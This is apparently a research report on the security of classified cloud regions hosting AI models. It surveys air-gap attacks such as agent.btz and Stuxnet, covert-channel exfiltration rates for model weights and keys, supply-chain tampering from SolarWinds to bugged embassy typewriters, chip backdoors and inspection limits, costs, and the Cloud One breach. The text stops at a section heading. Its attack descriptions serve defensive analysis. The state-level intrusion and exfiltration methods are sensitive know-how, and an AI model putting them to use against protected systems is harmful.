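The air gap kept the worm from reaching its controller directly, but the worm could save information to a removable drive, and that information could get out if someone later plugged the drive into a computer with internet access. The public record doesn't establish whether any secrets got out this way. The Defense Department banned removable drives that November and partly lifted the ban in February 2010. US officials came to suspect that Russian intelligence was behind the worm.

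Classified cloud regions now connect to the same networks that the agent.btz worm infected. Banning flash drives in the server hall wouldn't have kept the worm off SIPRNet, although a region's own access controls might have kept it from spreading further.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm was built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. News organizations have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

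The attackers started with the plant's suppliers. The security company Symantec traced the known infections to five organizations in Iran, which researchers later identified as firms involved in industrial equipment and control systems. The worm could travel on USB drives, across local networks and inside the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers, so an engineer could carry it into the plant during routine work. Dutch and American journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an earlier version inside.

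Windows accepted parts of the Stuxnet worm as genuine because the attackers had signed them with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Once it detected the plant's equipment, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

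Stuxnet needed no outside instructions once it arrived, so blocking all outbound traffic would have stopped it from reporting back but not from causing damage. A classified region probably has more guards and better-vetted suppliers than Natanz had, but like Natanz, it depends on outside specialists and imported files.

States have often crossed air gaps in similar ways. Banasik and Byrd write in *Defending sovereign workloads* (2024) that APT-30, a hacking group that researchers have linked to China, has had tools for this since 2005. In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed the 17 publicly known sets of malware for air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. The sample may be biased, since investigators can find a USB worm much more easily than a change made in a factory.

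### Covert channels

Malware can also send data without a cable or drive, by making a computer produce signals it normally wouldn't. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated dozens of these covert channels. Each one requires the attacker to get malware onto the computer and place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

The table gives the top measured speeds and how long it would take at each speed to send 128 bits (a 16-character password) and one terabyte. An AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte.

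| Signal | Distance | Top speed | Time for 128 bits | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, sensed by a neighboring computer (2015) | 40 centimeters | 8 bits per hour | 16 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise (2016) | Up to 8 meters | 900 bits per hour | 9 minutes | 1 million years |
| Magnetic field from a processor (2018) | Up to 1.5 meters | 40 bits per second | 3 seconds | 6,300 years |
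| Radio waves from memory chips (2024) | About 3 meters | 1,000 bits per second | 0.1 seconds | 250 years |
| Flickering hard-drive light (2017) | Line of sight | 4,000 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | 63 years |

These channels are fast enough to steal a password but far too slow to steal a large model. Even if 1,000 servers each sent 1,000 bits per second by radio without interfering with one another, sending a terabyte would take about three months, and the attacker would need receivers throughout the hall.

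A short message can still be enough to expose the weights. A thief who already had an encrypted copy, perhaps from a stolen backup drive, would need only the key, which is typically 128 or 256 bits long. Shielding against emissions weakens radio signals, but Guri's team found that low-frequency magnetic fields could pass through a Faraday cage. Keeping phones and other possible receivers away from the servers is a simpler defense, and a good one because the signals have a short range.

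### Attacks through trusted updates

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, shows how an attacker can get past a signature check. Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds' build system and added a back door to its network-management software. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Because the signature was genuine, checking it inside an air-gapped network would not have detected the back door.

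That back door had to contact a server on the internet for instructions, so an air gap would have made it much less useful. But attackers who knew their target was isolated could write code that acts by itself, as Stuxnet did, or that waits for an insider. Malware can also weaken a security setting without sending anything out, leaving an opening for someone who already has access to SIPRNet.

Operators can defend against a compromised build system by having separate teams build the same source code and compare the results. A difference suggests that someone has tampered with one of the systems. The comparison doesn't detect malicious code that a developer put in the source itself, so reviewers would have to find that by reading the source.

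An air gap removes the route that most attackers use and forces the rest to rely on people, equipment or files that are allowed inside. An operator can ban USB drives and visitors' laptops, but refusing updates would leave known flaws unpatched. Updates are therefore the main way in for an attacker with the resources of a state.

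## How the hardware is sourced and tracked

Only the government uses the servers in a classified region, but before they arrive, they have probably passed through chip plants, assembly lines and warehouses that mainly serve commercial customers. Someone who tampers with a server along the way can get the altered hardware into the region without a clearance or a network connection, because the region's own staff will bring it inside.

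The table covers a server's life from manufacture to destruction. None of the four providers publishes where the hardware for its classified regions comes from or how it travels, so parts of the last column are inference.

| Step | Main US rule | Who checks | Shared with the commercial fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Ban on chips from three Chinese companies, from December 2027 | Chip designer and manufacturer | Yes, for mass-market chips |
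| Board and server assembly | Bans on named Chinese suppliers; supply chain plans | Provider, which gives its plan to the Defense Department | Probably |
| Shipping and receipt | Supply chain plans; NSA guidance on testing | Provider | Unknown |
| Installation and use | Building accreditation; authorization to operate | Cleared staff and government officials | No |
| Repair and destruction | NSA rules on destroying storage | Cleared staff and government inspectors | No |

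### Chips from Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Nvidia Blackwell wafer made at a plant in Arizona. At the time, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Much of the memory comes from South Korea.

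Classified regions use the same products as commercial ones. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would expand its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions with Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips, both of which it also rents to ordinary customers. The hardware can therefore be isolated from the commercial world only after it is manufactured.

The Defense Department has had an alternative for some chips since 2004, when it set up the Trusted Foundry program. Government assessors accredit chip plants and related companies in the United States to make parts for sensitive systems under controlled conditions. The program's main plants belonged to IBM and then to GlobalFoundries, which in 2018 stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes, which leading AI chips need.

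The department's 2012 rules required an accredited supplier only for chips made specifically for military use, so they didn't cover processors that anyone can buy. Thiergart and colleagues think the program could help protect some AI hardware, but they note that a private company can use it only when working for the government. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defense customers in the United States. Nvidia or Amazon would have to redesign a chip before Intel could produce it, because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules.

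### What the rules require of suppliers

Two laws ban particular Chinese suppliers. The first, passed in 2018, bars agencies from buying equipment that relies on telecommunications gear from Huawei or ZTE, or on certain equipment from three other companies best known for cameras and radios. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies, with some exceptions, from signing contracts with companies that use this equipment themselves, so it affects a cloud provider's commercial business too. The second law takes effect in December 2027 and will bar agencies from buying electronics with chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT, China's leading makers of processors, flash memory and working memory respectively.

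Both laws apply to named companies, not to China as a whole, so a fan, cable or power unit from another Chinese company remains legal. AI data centers still depend on some Chinese components, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, a US think tank. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems as well as computers, and it wants governments to find out which Chinese parts these sites use. Providers of classified regions may be more careful, but they don't publish lists of their parts.

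For suppliers that aren't banned, the main rule is the Committee on National Security Systems directive *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2017). It binds agencies, and also contractors when their contracts require it. Agencies must decide which components are critical to a mission. They check all suppliers using public information, and for critical components they must also use secret intelligence about threats. Agencies must check subcontractors too, and must review their own response to each risk at least every two years.

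The committee acknowledges that national security systems depend on commercial parts, and that the original maker may no longer produce or support them. It therefore requires agencies to design systems that can withstand a bad component. But the committee's directive doesn't rule out foreign-made parts or require anyone to open a server, and an agency may accept a risk instead of removing it. Each agency also assesses itself once a year, and its report only has to include a contact's name and any changes to its strategy, policy and processes.

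The Defense Department carries out the directive through *DoDI 5200.44* (2024). The department also requires cloud providers to submit a supply chain plan with measures against counterfeits, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements*, a guide by the cloud auditor Schellman. NIST SP 800-161, a guide to supply chain risk, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that buyers keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them regularly and pass security requirements down to subcontractors.

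Outsiders can't read the providers' plans, but Amazon briefly described its practice in 2018 in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. It said it investigates all hardware before putting it into production, audits its supply chain partners, and uses its own designs for key components such as processors and networking equipment. Amazon can check deliveries of those components against its detailed designs, but other companies still manufacture them. The description covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether servers for classified regions get extra checks.

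### The Supermicro dispute

Amazon published that description while denying an October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* report that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, a California company. According to the report, the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other US companies.

All three companies denied it. Amazon said it had never found malicious chips in Supermicro boards in its systems. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had searched its emails and its data center, financial and shipping records and found no truth in the story, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*. Supermicro (2021) said it had hired an outside security firm to investigate its products and had never found such a chip. The Director of National Intelligence said at the time that he had seen no evidence of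 manipulation, and the NSA said it was "befuddled".

Bloomberg published broader claims in February 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. It reported that the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards, that the FBI had begun monitoring some Supermicro employees in 2012, and that Intel had suffered a similar incident in 2014. The NSA said it could not confirm the incident. Supermicro said no government agency had ever contacted it about these investigations.

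The denials were specific and on the record, although the companies had commercial reasons to deny the stories and officials might hide a real investigation. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, notes that a named source disavowed the first article and that the second relied heavily on anonymous or secondhand accounts. Bloomberg never retracted the first article, but nobody had publicly produced an altered board by the time the second appeared more than two years later. The attack is technically possible, but the claim that China carried it out remains unproven.

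### Tampering in transit

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by NSA, describes the best-documented case of tampered office equipment, which dates from the 1980s. In 1983 NSA learned that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA responded with Project GUNMAN, in which it replaced about ten tons of equipment at the US embassy in Moscow in 1984 and sent the old machines to Maryland for inspection. On July 23 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM electric typewriter, X-rayed the whole machine and found a bug.

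The searchers found bugs in 16 typewriters, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the consulate in Leningrad. The first had gone to Moscow in October 1976, so the operation had lasted about eight years. Each bug sat inside a metal bar that looked solid. When a typist pressed a key, small arms moved the type ball into position, and the bug sensed the movement of magnets in those arms. It stored up to eight characters at a time and sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post. The typewriters weren't connected to any network, so an air gap would not have protected them.

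American inspectors had examined typewriters in 1978 and missed the bugs. A technician expected any alteration to be in the power system and X-rayed only those parts, but the early bugs ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off remotely when a search team was nearby. When the bugs were on, they transmitted in the same frequency band as television stations, which hid their signals from the teams' equipment.

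Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters in transit to the embassy, according to Maneki. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour. The FBI couldn't find out who had used each typewriter, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. A cloud operator similarly needs records of serial numbers and custody so that staff who find one altered server can find every other machine that traveled with it.

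NSA staff took each piece of replacement equipment apart and X-rayed it to create a reference for later inspections. They sealed the machines in plastic bags that Soviet technicians couldn't copy and put microscopic marks on the staples that held the wrapping on the crates. Light sensors recorded whenever anyone opened a trailer door, and cleared couriers flew with the cargo. As far as NSA knows, nobody tampered with any of it. But the ten tons of equipment weighed only about as much as seven racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, each with 72 AI chips. Treating every rack in a large AI data center the same way would take far more work.

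NSA has also done the tampering itself. In the leaked staff newsletter *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (NSA, 2010), the head of an NSA unit wrote that employees intercept servers and routers being shipped to foreign targets. They take the equipment to a secret location, install devices called beacons, repack it and send it on. One beacon contacted NSA several months later and gave the agency access to the target's network. The newsletter became public in May 2014, according to ACLU's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2014).

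A leaked NSA catalogue of spying tools includes malicious firmware that runs when a computer starts. Someone without technical training could install it from a USB stick while a shipment was being intercepted. These are the NSA's own internal accounts, so its interception of shipments is as well established as GUNMAN.

An attacker must know which box is going to the target to intercept it, so hiding the destination is a useful defense. After the leak, the router maker Cisco began shipping equipment for some worried customers to unrelated addresses. A cloud provider could go further by picking servers at random from its commercial stock, much as builders of overseas SCIFs pick their materials.

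A supply chain separated from the factory onward would lose this protection, because anyone who found the right assembly line would know where its machines were going, but the operator could watch that line more closely. Using shared suppliers and separating the machines late and in secret may well be safer against interception, though not against an attacker who controls the factory. The providers don't disclose which approach they take.

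### Checking a server on arrival

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes how an organization should test new machines. The manufacturer creates a platform certificate, a signed list of the machine's components tied to its model and serial number. When the machine arrives, a program checks the signature and compares the list with the components inside. If a reseller has added memory or changed another part, it should supply a second certificate recording the change.

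The test also checks for a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that the Defense Department requires in its computers, and for Secure Boot, which blocks startup software that lacks a valid signature. NSA advises treating any machine that fails as defective and returning it. The guidance is not binding, and NSA accepts that organizations may have to test only a random sample until they can automate the process.

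The certificate can reveal that someone swapped a listed part after the machine left the factory, but it offers much less protection against the factory itself. NIST (2022) built and tested a similar system and notes that it relies on information the vendor stores in each device. If a corrupt factory installs a bad part and certifies it, the list will match. The program also can't detect an object that doesn't identify itself to the computer, such as a modern version of the bug in the typewriter's metal bar, so finding one requires X-raying or opening the machine.

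Most servers contain a management controller, a small computer that can restart the machine, change its settings and replace its firmware even when the main processor is off. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each designed security hardware to check a server's firmware. They presumably use it in their classified regions too, since a separate design for a few buildings would make little sense. But code with a valid signature can still be harmful, as the SolarWinds attack showed.

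For a classified region, it also matters where staff test the servers. They can send a bad server back if they test it before connecting it to anything classified, but they usually can't once it has processed secrets.

### Why failed parts stay inside

A drive that has held classified data has to stay under government rules until someone destroys it, so a failed one can't be returned under warranty as an ordinary office drive can. Overwriting doesn't make it unclassified, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), and staff may reuse a wiped drive only in the same classified environment. Old data may survive in worn or faulty areas that the drive has stopped using, which ordinary commands can't reach, and a broken drive may not respond to an erase command.

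NSA sets the methods of destruction. Under NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), staff could destroy solid-state storage by burning it or using a machine to reduce it to particles about two millimeters across. They could send the remains for disposal or recycling only after a declassification review. The current edition, *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026), still has a section on solid-state devices and another on newer hard drives that use heat to write data.

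Until then, staff must keep old classified equipment in a safe, vault or secure room. Failure to do so falls into the most serious of the department's three categories of security weakness, according to STIG Viewer (2026). "Nothing leaves" is a slight exaggeration, because a site without the right machinery can arrange for NSA or another defense organization to destroy the equipment. The site must protect the shipment on the way.

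AI accelerators, the processor boards that run AI models, are a less obvious case because their working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But the boards also carry flash chips that store firmware and keep their contents without power. An official might agree to release a board if staff removed and destroyed those chips, but the maker would be unlikely to honor its warranty, so keeping the whole board is simpler.

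The cost depends on how often parts fail. Meta reported that faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, a region with 10,000 chips would have about 900 such faults a year. A restart clears many faults, so the region would need far fewer than 900 new chips. If one fault in ten required a new chip, at an assumed price of $30,000, the region would spend about $2.7 million a year replacing chips that it couldn't exchange. If every fault required one, it would spend about $27 million.

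Companies such as Dell and HPE sell service contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements, so customers pay a fee instead of bearing an unpredictable loss. An operator also needs spare parts on site, since a repair technician without a clearance can't just arrive with a new board. The manufacturer can't examine failed parts from the region, which makes recurring defects harder to diagnose and removes a chance to notice tampering, since few people take working accelerators apart.

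### What inspection can find in an AI accelerator

NSA's 2023 guide describes new protocols that should let thousands of internal components prove their identity, but it doesn't mention accelerators. Recent Nvidia accelerators can already prove theirs. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret key, which it uses to sign a report on the firmware it is running. Staff check the signature and compare the report with reference values from Nvidia. In an air-gapped region, they must first import those values.

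This process, called attestation, can reveal a counterfeit chip or altered firmware. An X-ray can reveal an extra component on the circuit board if staff can compare it with an image of a genuine board. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance, for instance to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware.

None of these tests is likely to find a small change inside the chip. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a back door that took up about as much space as a single logic gate. An unusual sequence of ordinary instructions slowly charged a capacitor, which then gave the attacker's program full control. The processor behaved normally until someone ran that sequence, so routine testing would almost certainly have missed the back door. In an air-gapped region, the attacker would still need a way to run the sequence,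 perhaps through a tampered software update.

Inspectors can look for such changes with an electron microscope. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared images of four chips with design files in which they had planted 40 differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometer process. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a much finer process and have 208 billion transistors each. The method also destroys the chip and requires the design files, which AI chip companies keep secret.

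An operator could therefore take apart only a few accelerators from each delivery. This could expose a change a factory had made to every chip, if the inspectors could recognize it, but would probably miss a change to only a few chips.

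## What the regime costs in money, time and capability

The four providers don't publish what a classified region costs to build or run. Outsiders can see prices for secure rooms, the sizes of some government contracts and one very large investment plan from Amazon. These figures measure different things, and none isolates the cost of security.

### Building a secure room

Estimates of SCIF construction prices come mainly from firms that advise contractors. Area Development gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for SCIFs of all sizes. Plante Moran, an accounting and consulting firm, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000.

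Large SCIFs cost less per square foot partly because wall length grows more slowly than floor area. A square room of 1,000 square feet has about 126 feet of wall, while one of 100,000 square feet has about 1,265 feet, or ten times the wall for 100 times the floor. An approved door and lock also cost about the same whatever the size of the room.

A server hall should therefore fall toward the bottom of the range, but the prices mostly describe offices, which need far less cooling and power. The prices also appear to be for the whole finished room, including what an ordinary room would have cost, so the extra cost of making it secure is lower by an unknown amount.

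Estimates of how long a SCIF takes vary. Cushman & Wakefield allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Plante Moran gives six to 18 months for accreditation alone. In early 2025, Area Development gave 12 to 18 months for accreditation and warned that new rules could double that. The firms may be counting differently, since officials start reviewing plans during design and much of the accreditation can overlap with construction. Plante Moran and Cushman & Wakefield also sell advice on these projects, which gives them a reason to urge an early start.

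Cloud providers have waited at least as long. Google received IL6 authorization in May 2025 after nearly three years of work, according to Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business*, though it was also setting up a new government division during that time. Microsoft announced in December 2020 that it had finished building its Top Secret regions and was working with the government on accreditation. It announced the authorization in August 2021, so agencies could not use the finished regions for classified work for about eight months.

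### What the contract figures measure

The best-known numbers are contract values, but most of them are limits or estimates.

| Contract | Public figure | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, Amazon only | $600 million | 2013 to 2023 | Reported value of the contract |
| CIA, five providers | "Tens of billions" | 15 years from 2020 | Early estimate; the CIA never disclosed the ceiling |
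| Pentagon joint cloud, four providers | $9 billion | 2022 to 2028 | Most the Pentagon may order |
| Pentagon follow-on | $21.6 billion | Up to 10 years | Most the Pentagon may order |
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | At least A$2 billion | 10 years | Planned government spending to set up and run it |

The CIA's 2013 contract gave Amazon $600 million to supply cloud services to all the intelligence agencies, according to Konkel. Over ten years, that averages $60 million a year, which seems too little to pay for several data centers and their staff. Amazon presumably invested its own money, hoping to win more business later.

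The "tens of billions" estimate for the successor contract came from a CIA presentation to industry, according to Levinson's *CIA’s Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B*. The CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders, but Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that Amazon was still the only one with all the necessary security approvals at the time. An agency with Top Secret work to place that year therefore had little choice of provider, which would have weakened its bargaining position on price.

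The Pentagon's joint cloud contract shows the gap between a ceiling and actual spending most clearly. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would share $9 billion, but the award carried no funds, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*. An official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had awarded more than $3 billion in orders by about August 2025. Yet by September 2026 it had obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, only $1 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Amazon received $564 million of this and Microsoft $291 million.

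Both totals could be right. An order may cover several years while the Pentagon commits money for one year at a time, and the public data behind the lower figure may omit classified orders. Both totals also include unclassified work, so neither shows what the Pentagon spends on classified clouds.

*DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the follow-on contract again covers work at every level from unclassified to Top Secret/SCI. Bids were due on October 6, 2026, and DISA doesn't appear to have announced any winners yet. It is also preparing a companion contract open to smaller infrastructure companies, with awards planned for the third quarter of 2027. A specialist such as CoreWeave could presumably compete for it.

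Australia's figure comes closest to the cost of a complete classified cloud. Its government plans to spend at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion at the 2024 exchange rate) over a decade to "establish and operate" a Top Secret cloud with Amazon, according to the Prime Minister's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. Amazon is to build three sites, which Data Center Dynamics reports should be operating by 2027. That is about A$67 million per site per year, including construction. Australia hasn't published how much computing the sites will hold, so we can't calculate a price per server or per megawatt. The A$2 billion also excludes anything Amazon invests itself.

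### Amazon's $50 billion plan

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction beginning in 2026. GovCloud is unclassified, and Amazon hasn't disclosed how much of the capacity would go there.

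Amazon gave no locations or detailed construction schedule, according to MeriTalk. In June 2026 Dave Levy, the head of its public sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal," Konkel reported. An AWS blog post that August repeated the $50 billion figure but didn't mention any site, groundbreaking or money spent so far (AWS, 2026). The plan therefore suggests what Amazon thinks it could sell, but it doesn't show what a classified AI region has cost.

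The sum is almost 90 times what the Pentagon had obligated to Amazon under the joint contract in nearly four years. Intelligence agencies' spending is secret and may be much larger. The sum is also an "up to" figure, so Amazon can build less if customers don't come. Still, Amazon seems to expect government demand for AI to grow far beyond anything in the public contract data.

### Price differences

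No Secret or Top Secret region seems to have a public price list, so outsiders can't compare what the same server costs in a classified region and an ordinary one. In July 2025 AWS (2025) announced discounts of up to 79 percent in its Secret region for customers who commit to one or three years of use, but it didn't publish the underlying prices. A company that sells ready-made connections to Amazon's Top Secret cloud through the AWS marketplace also gives prices only by private quote.

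The nearest published comparisons are for unclassified government clouds:

- Amazon's eastern GovCloud region costs 17.8 percent more than Amazon's cheapest region for a standard set of servers, according to CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)*. It still ranks 27th of 36 regions, with the most expensive last, so some ordinary regions cost more.
- A small virtual machine costs $8.906 a month in Microsoft's government cloud and $7.592 in its ordinary one, according to TechTarget. That is a difference of about 17 percent.

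Classified regions probably charge more than this, because they have fewer customers to share the cost of guards, cleared staff and separate networks. The size of the premium is unknown. Large agencies also negotiate, so even a published price list might not show what they pay. In June 2026 Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work to its cloud. Amazon said the cost of moving had kept some agencies on their own computers.

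### Costs that don't appear on an invoice

If a provider hires an engineer at $250,000 a year and pays them through the average eight-month wait for a first Top Secret clearance, it spends about $166,000 in salary before they can do the job. It can give them unclassified work in the meantime, or compete with other contractors for people who already have clearances. Australia may face the same problem on a smaller scale. Brookes reports in *Australia’s Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty* that experts doubt the country has enough cleared people to build and run its new cloud.

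Classified regions also need more people for the same work. In an ordinary cloud, an engineer in Seattle can hand a fault to one in Dublin at the end of the day, but in a classified region the provider has to staff the night shift with cleared Americans. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people.

Customers pay for delays too. In July 2025 AWS (2025) brought a server type called C7i to its Secret region, two and a half years after Intel launched that generation of processors. Amazon says C7i gives up to 15 percent better performance for the money than the previous type, so customers without it were paying up to 15 percent more for the same work. Discount plans also reached the Secret region that month, more than five years after ordinary customers got them in November 2019.

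A region also needs spare servers for sudden demand, and these cost less per customer when many customers share them. Suppose each customer uses 100 servers on average, demand typically swings by 50 either way, and the swings are independent. To cover swings in total demand of twice the typical size, a provider with ten customers needs about 32 percent more servers than average demand requires, while a provider with 100 customers needs only 10 percent more. A classified region has few customers and can't rent its idle servers to the public. Its customers' demand may also rise together, since a military crisis would keep most of them busy at once.

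Keeping copies of an application in distant regions requires still more machines. If one region fails, an application that must move immediately needs spare servers already available in another. Ordinary clouds offer the same protection, but they can run interruptible work on their spare servers.

### A 100-megawatt example

For an AI data center, security might add only a small share to the bill because the chips cost so much. The hypothesis to test is that the secure building adds little, while staffing and delay cost more. A simple formula covers the first two:

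Uplift = (protected floor area × extra cost per square foot + extra yearly staff cost × years) ÷ (building + chips)

Amazon's plan, at $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, works out to about $38 million per megawatt, or $3.85 billion for a 100-megawatt hall. This estimate is rough because the plan mixes classified and unclassified regions and may already include some security costs.

The price per square foot comes from Area Development's range, with Plante Moran's figure for larger SCIFs as the middle value. The example counts the full price as an added cost, which overstates the cost of an ordinary secure room. But a server hall could cost more than an office, especially if officials required shielding around its large cooling openings.

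The other inputs are assumptions. The protected area is 100,000 square feet if it includes only tightly packed server halls, and 500,000 if it includes the whole building, with its offices and cooling equipment. In the low case, the operator hires nobody extra but pays 100 cleared employees $50,000 more each per year. The middle case adds 100 employees and the high case adds 300, at $250,000 each. Staffing 20 posts around the clock takes 100 people. All three cases run for five years.

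| Input | Low | Middle | High | Uplift if only this input changes from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected floor area (square feet) | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 5% to 10% |
| Extra cost per square foot | $350 | $500 | $1,000 | 6% to 10% |
| Extra staff cost per year | $5 million | $25 million | $75 million | 4% to 13% |
| **Total uplift** | **1.6%** | **6.5%** | **23%** | |

In the middle case, the secure building costs $125 million and five years of extra staff cost another $125 million. Together they add 6.5 percent to the $3.85 billion bill. Staffing affects the result most, largely because its assumed range is the widest. It also has the least public evidence, so a provider's real staffing numbers would improve the estimate more than better construction prices would.

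As hypothesized, the building adds little to the cost in the low and middle cases, about 1 and 3 percent respectively. In the high case it adds 13 percent, which is hard to call small. Packing the chips more tightly would lower these percentages, because the cost of the shell depends on floor area, while the cost of the chips depends mostly on how many there are. Fitting the same chips into half the space would halve the shell cost.

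The claim about staffing is less well supported. Staff cost less than the building in the low and high cases and the same in the middle one. In the middle case, staff would cost more if the operator needed more than 100 extra people or ran the hall for more than five years.

The formula also leaves out the costs of replacing failed chips and keeping spares, which could matter as much. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. If one fault in ten required a new $30,000 chip that the operator couldn't exchange under warranty, replacements would cost about $68 million over five years at the failure rate Meta reported. Keeping a tenth of the chips as spare capacity would tie up $250 million, as much as the building and staff combined cost in the middle case.

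### Pricing a six-month delay

Suppose the same hall is finished and full of chips, but the government takes six months longer than planned to approve it. If the $2.5 billion of chips and servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose $250 million of it during the delay. The owner also has $3.85 billion tied up in the project, which costs another $192 million at an assumed 10 percent a year. The delay therefore costs about $440 million. That is 11 percent of the project's cost and three and a half times the cost of the secure building in the middle case.

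The cost of the delay depends mainly on when the chips arrive. If the operator expects the delay and postpones delivery, only the building sits idle, and the cost falls to about $67 million. The operator might also get newer chips. But the operator can't always postpone an order, and officials can't fully assess a system that hasn't been installed. The operator could install a small part of the cluster for the assessment and add the rest after approval, provided the authorizing official agreed to treat the additions as routine.

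The cost can also be measured as lost income. If customers would have paid $3 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips would have earned about $660 million in six months, before electricity and other running costs. This figure shouldn't be added to the $440 million, because the income would have had to cover the chips' depreciation and financing costs. A government that wanted the hall for urgent intelligence work might value those months at much more than any rental price.

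If the chips are already in place, delay costs more than both the building and the extra staff in the low and middle cases. In the high case, the building alone costs slightly more than the delay. Testing this properly would require the accounts and schedules for two halls of the same design, one of them classified, and no provider has published them.

By the same arithmetic, each day that the whole hall stands idle costs about $2.4 million. A failed chip stops the hall only briefly if a spare can take over its work. A software fault that affects every server is far more expensive, because the developers who could fix it fastest may not have clearances. If that adds a week to the repair, the operator loses about $17 million, roughly the cost of 100 extra employees for eight months.

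## How well it has held against foreign states

Agencies pay these costs mainly to keep foreign intelligence services out. There appears to be no public report of a foreign state breaking into a classified cloud region, either by taking control of its machines or by copying data from inside without permission. This excludes cases where an insider reads a secret report at an agency's own desk, even if a region stores the report. Jack Teixeira, for example, read Top Secret reports on his unit's own computers. Agencies can therefore lose secrets they store in a region even if no foreign state has broken into it.

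The clouds and networks the government uses for unclassified work have a much worse record. Their breaches help show which routes of attack a classified region closes.

### Cloud One

In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Cloud One combines services from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, and it runs programs that collect air defense radar data and track munitions at more than 200 sites. Staff found the intrusion while upgrading the system. Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were or whether they took any data, so a foreign state may not have been involved.

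According to *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026), the hackers used a software flaw to reach the platform's control plane, the software that coordinates everything else. An anonymous source gave the Associated Press a milder account, calling the breach a minor nuisance that happened in early 2026 and didn't affect classified systems (KSL, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*). If the date is right, the hackers got in more than six months before anyone noticed.

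The Air Force's response suggests the incident was serious. It stopped moving older programs to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there, which left staff unable to fix new, serious software flaws. Investigators also called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

An air gap would have blocked this route if the hackers came in from the internet, which is likely but unconfirmed. In an IL6 cloud, they would first have needed a way onto SIPRNet. But the flaw might still have been there, since it isn't publicly known whether it was in custom code or in a commercial product that classified regions also use.

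The hackers also seem to have attacked the layer that the Air Force and its contractors built on top of the commercial clouds. Customers of classified regions build similar layers, which a provider's own authorization doesn't cover.

### The stolen Microsoft key

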